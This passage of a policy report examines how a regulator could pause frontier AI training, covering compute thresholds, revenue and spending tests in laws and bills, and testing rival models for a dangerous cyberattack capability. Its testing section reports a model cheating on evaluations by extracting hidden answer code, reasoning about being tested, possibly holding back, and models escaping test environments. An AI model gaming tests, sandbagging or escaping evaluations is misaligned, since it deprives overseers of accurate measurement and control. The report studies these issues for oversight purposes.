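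A relative band also needs a reference point, and the largest run so far is the wrong one if a smaller model triggers the pause. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, so a factor-of-ten band starts at 5 × 10^25, and the model that triggered the pause used 3 × 10^25. The pause would then not bind the developer that triggered it, or any rival of similar size. The regulator should measure down from the triggering model or the largest run, whichever used less compute, and set no upper limit.

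### Which operations count

A regulator can compare two companies' training compute only if both count the same operations. Under the European Commission's approach, as described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a provider must add up all the computing that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. That includes pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by another model). Reinforcement learning also updates parameters, so it counts. A compute limit of this kind therefore avoids Kaplan's objection to limits on pretraining loss.

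Abandoned experiments seem to fall outside the count, because they never update the final model's parameters. They are a large part of what laboratories do. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Leaving out abandoned experiments makes sense if the aim is to predict what one model can do, but it understates how much compute the company used in learning to build it.

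The Commission's guidelines also cover small models made from large ones. A developer can distil a model by training a smaller one to imitate it, or quantise it by storing its parameters less precisely. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the count then includes the compute used for both the original model and the conversion. A pause should copy this rule, since a compressed model can keep much of a dangerous skill even when the conversion itself uses little compute.

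Companies that modify somebody else's model become providers only if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not?*. If the original took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, a third is about 1.7 × 10^26, and only Grok-3 exceeds that in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. This threshold would exclude nearly all start-ups that adapt other people's models. That suits a pause on very large training runs, but it is less suitable when the danger is a specific skill such as cyberattack, because a company can improve one skill with far fewer operations than it takes to train the whole model.

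Timing is another difficulty. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the EU's compute line or they expect it to, and must give their estimate and method. The duty to report an expected crossing matters most, because a notice sent two weeks after a crossing could arrive when training had already finished. A developer that put 600,000 H100s on a single run at 35% utilisation would pass 10^26 operations in under six days.

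### Who checks the figure

Developers report their own training compute, and mostly nobody outside the company verifies it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of confirming a reported figure, or of confirming that a company had reported all its runs. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and PPC Land reports that its full enforcement powers begin in August 2026. The fear of a fine probably keeps large companies roughly honest about their figures, but officials would still need independent evidence to check them against.

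Cloud companies' billing records are the best candidate for checking a developer's training compute. Ansari rates them as usable now because providers already log chip type, hours and power draw for commercial reasons. But the records show only what customers rent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, so a regulator could check their accounts against another company's records. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train largely in data centres owned by their own corporate groups, so a regulator would be asking each company to confirm its own account.

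Electricity meters would work for everyone, but only as a coarse check, because a data centre running climate simulations can draw power in the same way as one training a model. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Classifiers that use power and network data together have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested them against a company that tries to disguise its work. Counters built into the chips would be more reliable but, by one estimate Ansari cites, they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become common.

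Without company figures, a regulator would have to estimate training compute as Epoch AI does, from published details, known hardware and benchmark scores. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Models*, sorts its estimates into three grades, accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. These margins are almost exactly as wide as the three relative bands in Kumar and Manning's forecast, so a regulator with only public information could not apply a half-order band. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it believed to be under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out.

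### How well compute predicts ability

When a company doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. The errors in these estimates give a rough measure of how loosely compute and ability are related. When Epoch held out each known model in turn and estimated its compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which put it below the EU's threshold by compute and above it by performance. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model with nearly five times its compute. The sample is small, and the tests measure general ability. Skill at attacking computers probably follows compute less closely, because it depends more on what a developer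 chooses to train for.

Newer models further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Epoch judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and more capable. A rule that covered only training runs larger than any before would have missed GPT-5. Efficiency gains keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so the models that fall under a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year.

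Recent systems also get some of their ability from inference, the computing a model does when somebody uses it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. It gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference at inference. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it may be too generous. If it were right, the second model would fall outside every relative band discussed here. Developers can avoid compute rules in other ways too, and a company that stands to lose a year's revenue if it is listed has a strong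 incentive to find them.

### Compute as a filter, and how wide to make it

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that they are shortsighted because they ignore capability gains at inference and assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support. She also doubts that more compute always means more risk.

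Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and uses it as the most appropriate measure for now. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, and urged governments to keep the power to replace the metric as well as the threshold. Ansari cites Pistillo and colleagues, who find thresholds practical but want capability tests and post-release monitoring alongside them. Ansari also cites Erben and colleagues, who worked out in detail how the EU could measure and update its threshold but left inference as an open problem. The usual defence, which Kumar and Manning take from Heim and Koessler, is that compute is an initial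 filter that picks out models for a closer look, and what happens to those models then depends on other evidence.

Using training compute as a filter to decide which companies to test is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds sweep in harmless companies, because those companies can be tested and cleared. It doesn't address the complaint that thresholds miss companies they should catch, because a company the filter leaves out isn't tested, and the mistake stays hidden until something goes wrong. Hooker's point about inference is a complaint of this second kind. A regulator who accepts it should widen the band and keep the power to test a smaller developer on other evidence, such as a strong result on a public cyber benchmark.

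Epoch's numbers give a rough idea of how wide the band should be. Two models of equal ability can differ in training compute by a factor of about 5, at the upper end of Epoch's interval, and even its best compute estimates can be off by a factor of 3, which makes a combined factor of 15. A band of half an order of magnitude is therefore much too narrow, and a band of one order could miss a rival that had the dangerous ability. One and a half orders leaves some room. On the mid-2025 list, that width would have meant testing nine developers instead of five. A test burdens a company far less than a pause does, so by the reasoning about the two errors it is worth testing even a rival that is unlikely to be dangerous.

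For the same reason, an order to stop work at once needs a narrower band. A band covering developers within a factor of ten of the triggering model's training compute would be defensible for the few weeks that testing takes. Developers that used 10 to 32 times less compute than that model could keep working until their test results came in. If the regulator had only compute figures and could not test developers, the case for pausing rivals would be weak at any band width.

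The regulator should also fix the lower limit on the day of the trigger. Kumar and Manning say the choice between absolute and relative bands depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A pause responds to a specific dangerous ability, which does not become safer because someone trains a bigger model. If the band kept rising with the largest run, companies would be released from the pause just as efficiency gains brought the ability within their reach. In the example, the limit for testing would start at about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and any later change should lower it.

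## Adding a company test: revenue, research spending and corporate groups

A compute threshold spares small companies only while computing stays expensive. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a Georgetown University research centre, put the cost of training the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a developer rents H100 chips at an illustrative $2 an hour and gets 35% of their peak speed. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $160 million, and a run of 10^25 costs about $16 million, which a well-backed start-up can raise. Halving the rental price would halve both figures.

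Lawmakers have therefore added a money test to the compute test. California's legislature first applied one to the model, in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment required that the computing also cost at least $100 million. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, applies the money test to the company instead. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (companies in the same corporate group), had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

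The revenue test in SB 53 determines which duties a developer has. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but only large ones must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Gluck found the same two tiers in New York's amended law (*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). If a pause bound only the upper tier, the $500 million threshold would matter far more, because a company just below it could keep training while its rivals stopped.

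### The figures in current laws and bills

The federal proposals differ more. In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released the Great American AI Act, which LawAI, a legal research institute, describes as a discussion draft. According to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026), it defined large developers by the same threshold, $500 million of revenue in the previous year. In July the pair turned one part of the draft into a bill, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), cut the revenue figure to $50 million, added a spending test and created a tier of "very large" developers, whose safety practices licensed outside organisations would assess.

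Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and it measures the training run by its cost in dollars. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, would cover companies that train very large models and meet either a revenue test or a research-spending test, according to Baker Botts. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both override state laws on frontier AI, including Illinois's SB 315, according to Hashim (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

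| Law or proposal | Stage | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500M revenue in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Over 10^26 FLOP, with a link to New York | Over $500M annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large | House bill | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50M revenue and at least $1B of AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | House bill | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5B revenue and at least $10B of AI spending in 36 months |
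| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Over $100M of compute at cloud prices | At least $500M revenue from the technology in the previous year |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Over $500M revenue in the previous year |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Very large models | Over $500M a year from AI, or over $1B a year on AI research |

A Senate bill may join them. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported in October that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks, but it gave no figures for the bill's scope.

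The amount of computing needed to reach the Kill Switch Act's $100 million line rises as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, and at $1 it buys twice as many. That keeps small firms out, but a dangerous ability also becomes cheaper to train over time, so a dollar line would leave more of the models that have it uncovered.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

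*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), written before Ball joined the White House science office, makes the fullest argument for a company test. It proposes dropping the model from the test and applying the law to any business that spends enough on advanced AI.

They start with the difficulty of counting operations. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its computing for customers count as training? A covered model might also invent a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the limit. Lawmakers could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the limit.

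Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems, or run hundreds of small models in parallel. They imagine a company that has a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. A rule that examined each model alone could clear both, although the company could combine them. The law already treats banks and medicines differently for a similar reason. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

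Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of frontier companies changes more slowly than the models do. They count five to ten such firms in the United States.

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to two objections to their spending test. The first is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that courts already know how to look behind shell companies and treat commonly run firms as one business, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They worry more about the second objection, that a spending test will miss companies well behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to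 them. They maintain that the leading firms would still need rules of their own, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

Their clause counts research according to its "express or foreseeable aim", so officials would also have to decide how much of a shared data centre, or of a team that builds advertising tools as well, serves that aim. The FRONTIER Act removes one source of dispute by counting spending whether a company books it as a cost at once or spreads it over several years, but it does not say how to divide shared costs.

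A bigger limitation is that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed the test for regulation that helps the government learn about risks. They leave the duties open, from simple disclosure to inspections like those of nuclear plants. A pause would harm a wrongly included company far more than disclosure would. A billion dollars of research spending shows that a company could plausibly have built a dangerous model, but it is weak evidence that it has.

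The Center for Data Innovation would instead have Congress direct the Commerce Department's testing centre to define frontier models by the capabilities that create the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous properties, since finding one would bring them under the law. This objection is strong if only developers that find something must test, but much weaker if the law requires every large company to test and uses the results only to decide who must stop. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for something close to this in a footnote, saying that a rule for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if lawmakers write it cautiously.

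### The dispute over 10^25 operations

The choice between compute and money thresholds became a public dispute in October 2026, when Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft set its compute line at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote on X that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that the line is about 100 times below the leading models, and that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge over small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

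Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If a training run of that size costs around $16 million, Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold alone would reach start-ups.

But Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, also has a financial test. The rules would not apply to a company until its yearly AI revenue passed $500 million or its research budget passed $1 billion. Few companies that large are start-ups, so if the bill keeps this test, most of the objection no longer applies.

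Anthropic's reply concentrated on complaints other than the compute line. In remarks reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language. He named four main criticisms: how far the bill overrode state laws, how hard it made blocking a model, how much harm a model had to threaten, and whether the text reflected the summer's incidents. Anthropic promised changes after a backlash from people who thought the bill too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

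For a triggered pause, 10^25 is a sensible threshold for testing because it is close to the lower testing limit in the earlier example, but it is too low for an order to stop work.

### Who slips past and who is caught needlessly

A laboratory could raise several billion dollars, spend $1.5 billion a year on research and sell nothing. California and New York would not count it as large. The Kill Switch Act would not cover it either, since that bill applies only to companies that offer their technology to others. The FRONTIER Act would also miss it, because a developer must exceed both the spending and the revenue figures. Bank interest might lift it over the revenue figure, since $1 billion on deposit at 4% earns about $120 million in three years, but the bill's definitions do not explain whether "gross revenues" include interest. Anthropic's framework and Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would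 both cover the laboratory, because spending alone is enough. Leaving out such a laboratory is the most serious omission for a pause, because a developer with no customers can put all its chips into training while its rivals are paused.

Revenue tests also lag behind a company's growth. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large under SB 53 until 1 January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's test applies on the first day of every month and covers the previous three years, which shortens the delay.

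A revenue test can also bind a large company with a minor model. SB 53 counts revenue from any business, so a bank or an oil company that trained one mediocre model above 10^26 would have the same duties as OpenAI. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only revenue from AI. The Kill Switch Act does too, but it also covers companies that earn enough from products built on other people's models. That makes sense for a duty to switch a system off, but not for a pause on training. Binding a company with a minor model does little harm, however, if the order stops only its largest training runs and leaves the rest of its business alone. By the reasoning about the two errors, a regulator should worry less about this mistake than about missing a laboratory with no revenue.

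Affiliate clauses exist because many laboratories belong to much larger groups. Under SB 53, Alphabet's revenue counts, so Google DeepMind's own sales don't matter. The test is control, so an investor with a minority stake normally stays outside the group. The definitions in the two House bills don't specify how large a stake amounts to control. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act recognises affiliates only where one company controls another through an intermediary, so a laboratory owned directly by its parent could argue that it has no affiliates. This looks like a drafting slip. The Kill Switch Act uses the ordinary wording, which covers direct control.

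Joint ventures are harder to cover. If two companies each own half of a laboratory and neither controls it, the venture may have no affiliates and no revenue of its own. It could then train on its parents' chips while both parents obeyed a pause. New York's law offers a partial remedy. As Gluck notes, large private developers must tell the state who has held 5% or more of them over the past five years. A pause law could use such filings to treat a venture as part of every parent that supplies a substantial share of its money, chips or researchers. But New York's rule applies only to developers that already count as large, so a pause law would have to require filings from every developer above the compute line.

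Contracts raise a similar question, because one firm can pay another to train a model. The contractor has clearly trained it, and the customer has arguably "initiated the training", in the words of SB 53. Spending tests handle this fairly well. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so the fee counts towards the customer's total and the cost of the work counts towards the contractor's. The safest pause order would name both companies and anyone else due to receive the weights, because otherwise a paused company could hire an unpaused one to train its model.

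### Who may change the figures

All of these numbers will become outdated. LawAI, commenting on the draft California policy report, warned that a definition can over time cover too many models, too few, or both at once, and that lawmakers tend not to include a way to update it.

In California only the legislature can change the definitions, but from 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. Its recommendations must align with any federal definition, so far as that fits the law's purposes. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than compute, at least for listed companies, which publish audited accounts. New York gives its regulators rule-making power, according to Gluck, and the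 Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security update its definitions every year. By contrast, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called rule-making "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought this might make some sense if one did not trust the executive branch to use the power responsibly.

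The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending figures, but never lower them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the aim is to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The official would also have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, although those gains are a reason to lower the compute line. Each change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, so a six-month pause could end before a new figure applied. A pause law needs to let officials move the figures in both directions and bring smaller developers in for testing immediately.

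## Testing rivals' models for the same dangerous capability

Training compute, revenue and research spending show only which companies could have built a dangerous model. To learn which of them have, a regulator must test their models for the ability that set off the pause, and it should work in this order:

1. Write down the dangerous capability and choose the test, which should be the one on which the triggering model crossed the threshold.
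2. Obtain each rival's strongest model, including any that the company has not released.
3. Put the same effort into drawing out each model's ability.
4. Decide how close a rival must come to the triggering model to count as equivalent, and how many runs that takes, before seeing any results.
5. Run the tests, announce a decision and allow a retest.

Each step involves choices that can change the outcome. An official who makes these choices after seeing the scores can use them to cover a disfavoured company or spare a favoured one.

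### Choosing the test

A test is useful only if it can still tell strong models apart. ExploitBench would no longer be suitable because GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI's set of newly disclosed software flaws and its expert trials against a hardened browser and operating system would be better, though the regulator would need new flaws once rivals had seen the old ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that could also be used for these tests. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a new checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5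 finished it in 3 of 10.

Mythos Preview did not lead on two other measures from the same institute. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on expert-level exercises in single skills, such as reverse engineering, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and an earlier Mythos Preview 68.6%. According to the news site The Decoder, both models completed about 22 of the range's 32 steps on average when each could use 100 million tokens. If the threshold concerns an attack that a model carries out alone from start to finish, completed attacks are the right measure.

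Strong models all look equivalent on tests that are too easy for them. AISI has six narrow tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and so did GPT-5.5 once AISI lifted its limit on tokens. A regulator with only those six tasks would have found no difference between the two models and couldn't have told how much harder a task either could solve.

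The ranges also have a weakness, because nobody defends the simulated networks and the model starts with a foothold inside. Two models that perform equally well there might perform very differently against a security team that notices failed attempts. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these abilities carry over to defended systems.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard in the government's classified benchmark and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers. Separating the assessor from the standard-setter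 matters more for a triggered pause than for a voluntary review, because the result could stop a company's work.

### Legal power to obtain the models

The European Union has the strongest powers to demand a model for testing. *Article 92* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risk, or to check a provider's compliance when other information is insufficient. *Article 90* allows a panel of scientists to prompt an investigation by sending the Office an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts, request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

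The European Commission issued detailed rules in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Testers' access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which helps keep the test questions secret from the company.

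*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers fit a triggered pause poorly, because the Commission would have to proceed one provider at a time, and the restrictions in the article apply to a model's place on the market, not its training. In urgent cases, the July rules allow interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order to keep a model off the market. But the Commission must first find, on the face of it, that the provider has infringed the Act. A rival that has met all its duties does not infringe the Act merely because its model is as capable as the triggering one.

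The largest gap is unreleased models, which may include a company's strongest. The Act's obligations generally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and one of its recitals excludes models that a company uses before then solely for research, development and prototyping. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines two readings that could cover internally used models. Under one, a company places a model on the market by building it into a system that it uses internally. Under the other, "placing on the market" covers any business use, including the provider's own. Both are arguable, and a company facing a pause would contest them.

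So far the Commission has asked questions but has not reported testing anything under these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* records the first binding information requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about external testing. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, admitted that her officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, say formal investigations could open in December or January.

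Britain and the United States rely on agreements instead. The British institute had hands-on access to Mythos Preview months before the EU's powers took effect. By May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about that model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions to measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses.

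But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the American agreements are voluntary and that the centre has no permanent legal standing. Companies cooperate now because testing burdens them little and may earn them goodwill. A company that could lose six months of training because of a test would have a good reason to stop cooperating. State law would not fill the gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law under which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims.

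In mid-2025 OpenAI ran its safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests, and both published their results that August. They looked mainly at behaviour, such as whether a model resisted attempts to bypass its rules, flattered users or deceived them. Neither tried to establish whether two models had the same dangerous ability, and OpenAI cautioned that unequal access and its greater familiarity with its own models made exact comparison difficult.

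The exercise is a precedent for competitors giving each other access to their models, but no decision depended on the results. Under a triggered pause, the triggering developer would gain if its rivals also had to stop, so it would have a motive to find the capability in their models. A regulator could still use that motive by inviting the developer to suggest ways of eliciting the capability and having independent testers try them.

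### Equal effort at elicitation

Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, carries out its commands and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that models must work out without instructions, does not test dangerous abilities. But ARC Prize, which runs it, has published an unusually clear measurement of how much a harness can affect a score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long histories, Astra scored 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% there even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

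Earlier models gained too, though not by the same proportion. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change took GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public set of games. Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had published that comparison without mentioning the different harnesses. Astra is far ahead either way, but a mismatch like this could reverse the order of closer rivals.

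The regulator should put the same effort into testing each model. Each would get the same number of expert days, the same token budget, equal opportunity for extra training on the task, and a trial in both its developer's best harness (the software that runs the model) and the regulator's own. Its highest score would count. ARC Prize gives every model the same plain harness for fairness, but this is the wrong choice for a dangerous capability, because a skilled attacker would use whatever software brought out the most in the model. A plain harness would also favour models that happen to work well with one.

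The token budget has to be generous, because under a tight limit a rival's model that needs more tokens to reach the same result would look harmless. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says this limit understates what they can do. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

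Equal effort will be hard to achieve. The triggering developer's staff may have worked on their own model for months before it crossed the threshold, while outside testers may have a few weeks with each rival's. Rivals won't want to help them, so testers will tend to underestimate rivals' models. The regulator can reduce this bias by requiring rivals to hand over their internal test results and set-up instructions. When METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a set-up guide for outside assessors, a version of the model without its usual guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning.

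### Scoring, cheating and models that recognise a test

Sol's result in that evaluation also depended heavily on the scoring rule. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) put Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a wide range, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remained on the longest tasks.

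METR considered none of the three measurements robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, the same runs would put Sol at nearly seven working weeks. If a pause covered every model within a certain distance of Mythos, the choice of scoring rule alone could determine whether it bound OpenAI.

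For most abilities, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the work. But a model that cheats on a cyberattack test by breaking into the testers' own system has used the skill that worries the regulator. The break-in is evidence of ability, though it would be wrong to score it as a finished attack on the simulated network.

 

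The regulator should therefore record escapes and break-ins separately, and say in advance what weight they carry.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed Sol reasoning substantially about the evaluation environment. A model that held back would look weaker than it is, and the regulator would leave its developer off the list. Testers can look for signs of holding back in the model's reasoning, compare its test scores with its performance in ordinary use, and train it briefly on the task to see whether the score jumps. METR warns that outside tests before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

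METR was also limited by a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator would need testers whose findings the company cannot block.

### Why ten runs cannot separate two models

Mythos Preview appears to have a clear lead in AISI's range results, with six successes against three. The calculations from here on are this report's own, based on AISI's counts, and AISI has not endorsed them.

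Fisher's exact test measures how likely chance is to produce such a gap. The two models succeeded in 9 of their 20 combined attempts. If they were equally good, any 9 of the 20 attempts would be as likely to succeed as any other 9. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 attempts from 20, and in 62,120 of them one model gets at least six successes and the other at most three. This gives p ≈ 0.37, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

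A few weeks earlier, AISI had counted 3 successes in 10 attempts for the older Mythos Preview checkpoint and 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The new checkpoint succeeded 6 times, and the same calculation again gives p ≈ 0.37 for the difference between the two checkpoints. AISI has better evidence of improvement from its second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before and which the new checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

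The p-value of 0.37 does not show that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are equivalent. It means only that the data cannot rule out equality, and small samples can rule out very little. If one model succeeded in all three attempts and another failed in all three, Fisher's test would give p = 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. A regulator that treated "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence could cover any company it liked by running very few tests.

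Mythos Preview's observed lead over GPT-5.5 was 30 percentage points, but with ten runs each, the approximate 95% interval extends from a 12-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 72-point lead for Mythos Preview. The models might be equally reliable, or one might be several times as reliable as the other.

### Showing that two models are equivalent

To show equivalence, the regulator must first say how large a difference it would ignore. This is the margin. It then has to rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. Statisticians do this with two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the rival is much worse and one against the possibility that it is much better. The number of runs each model needs is approximately

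n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

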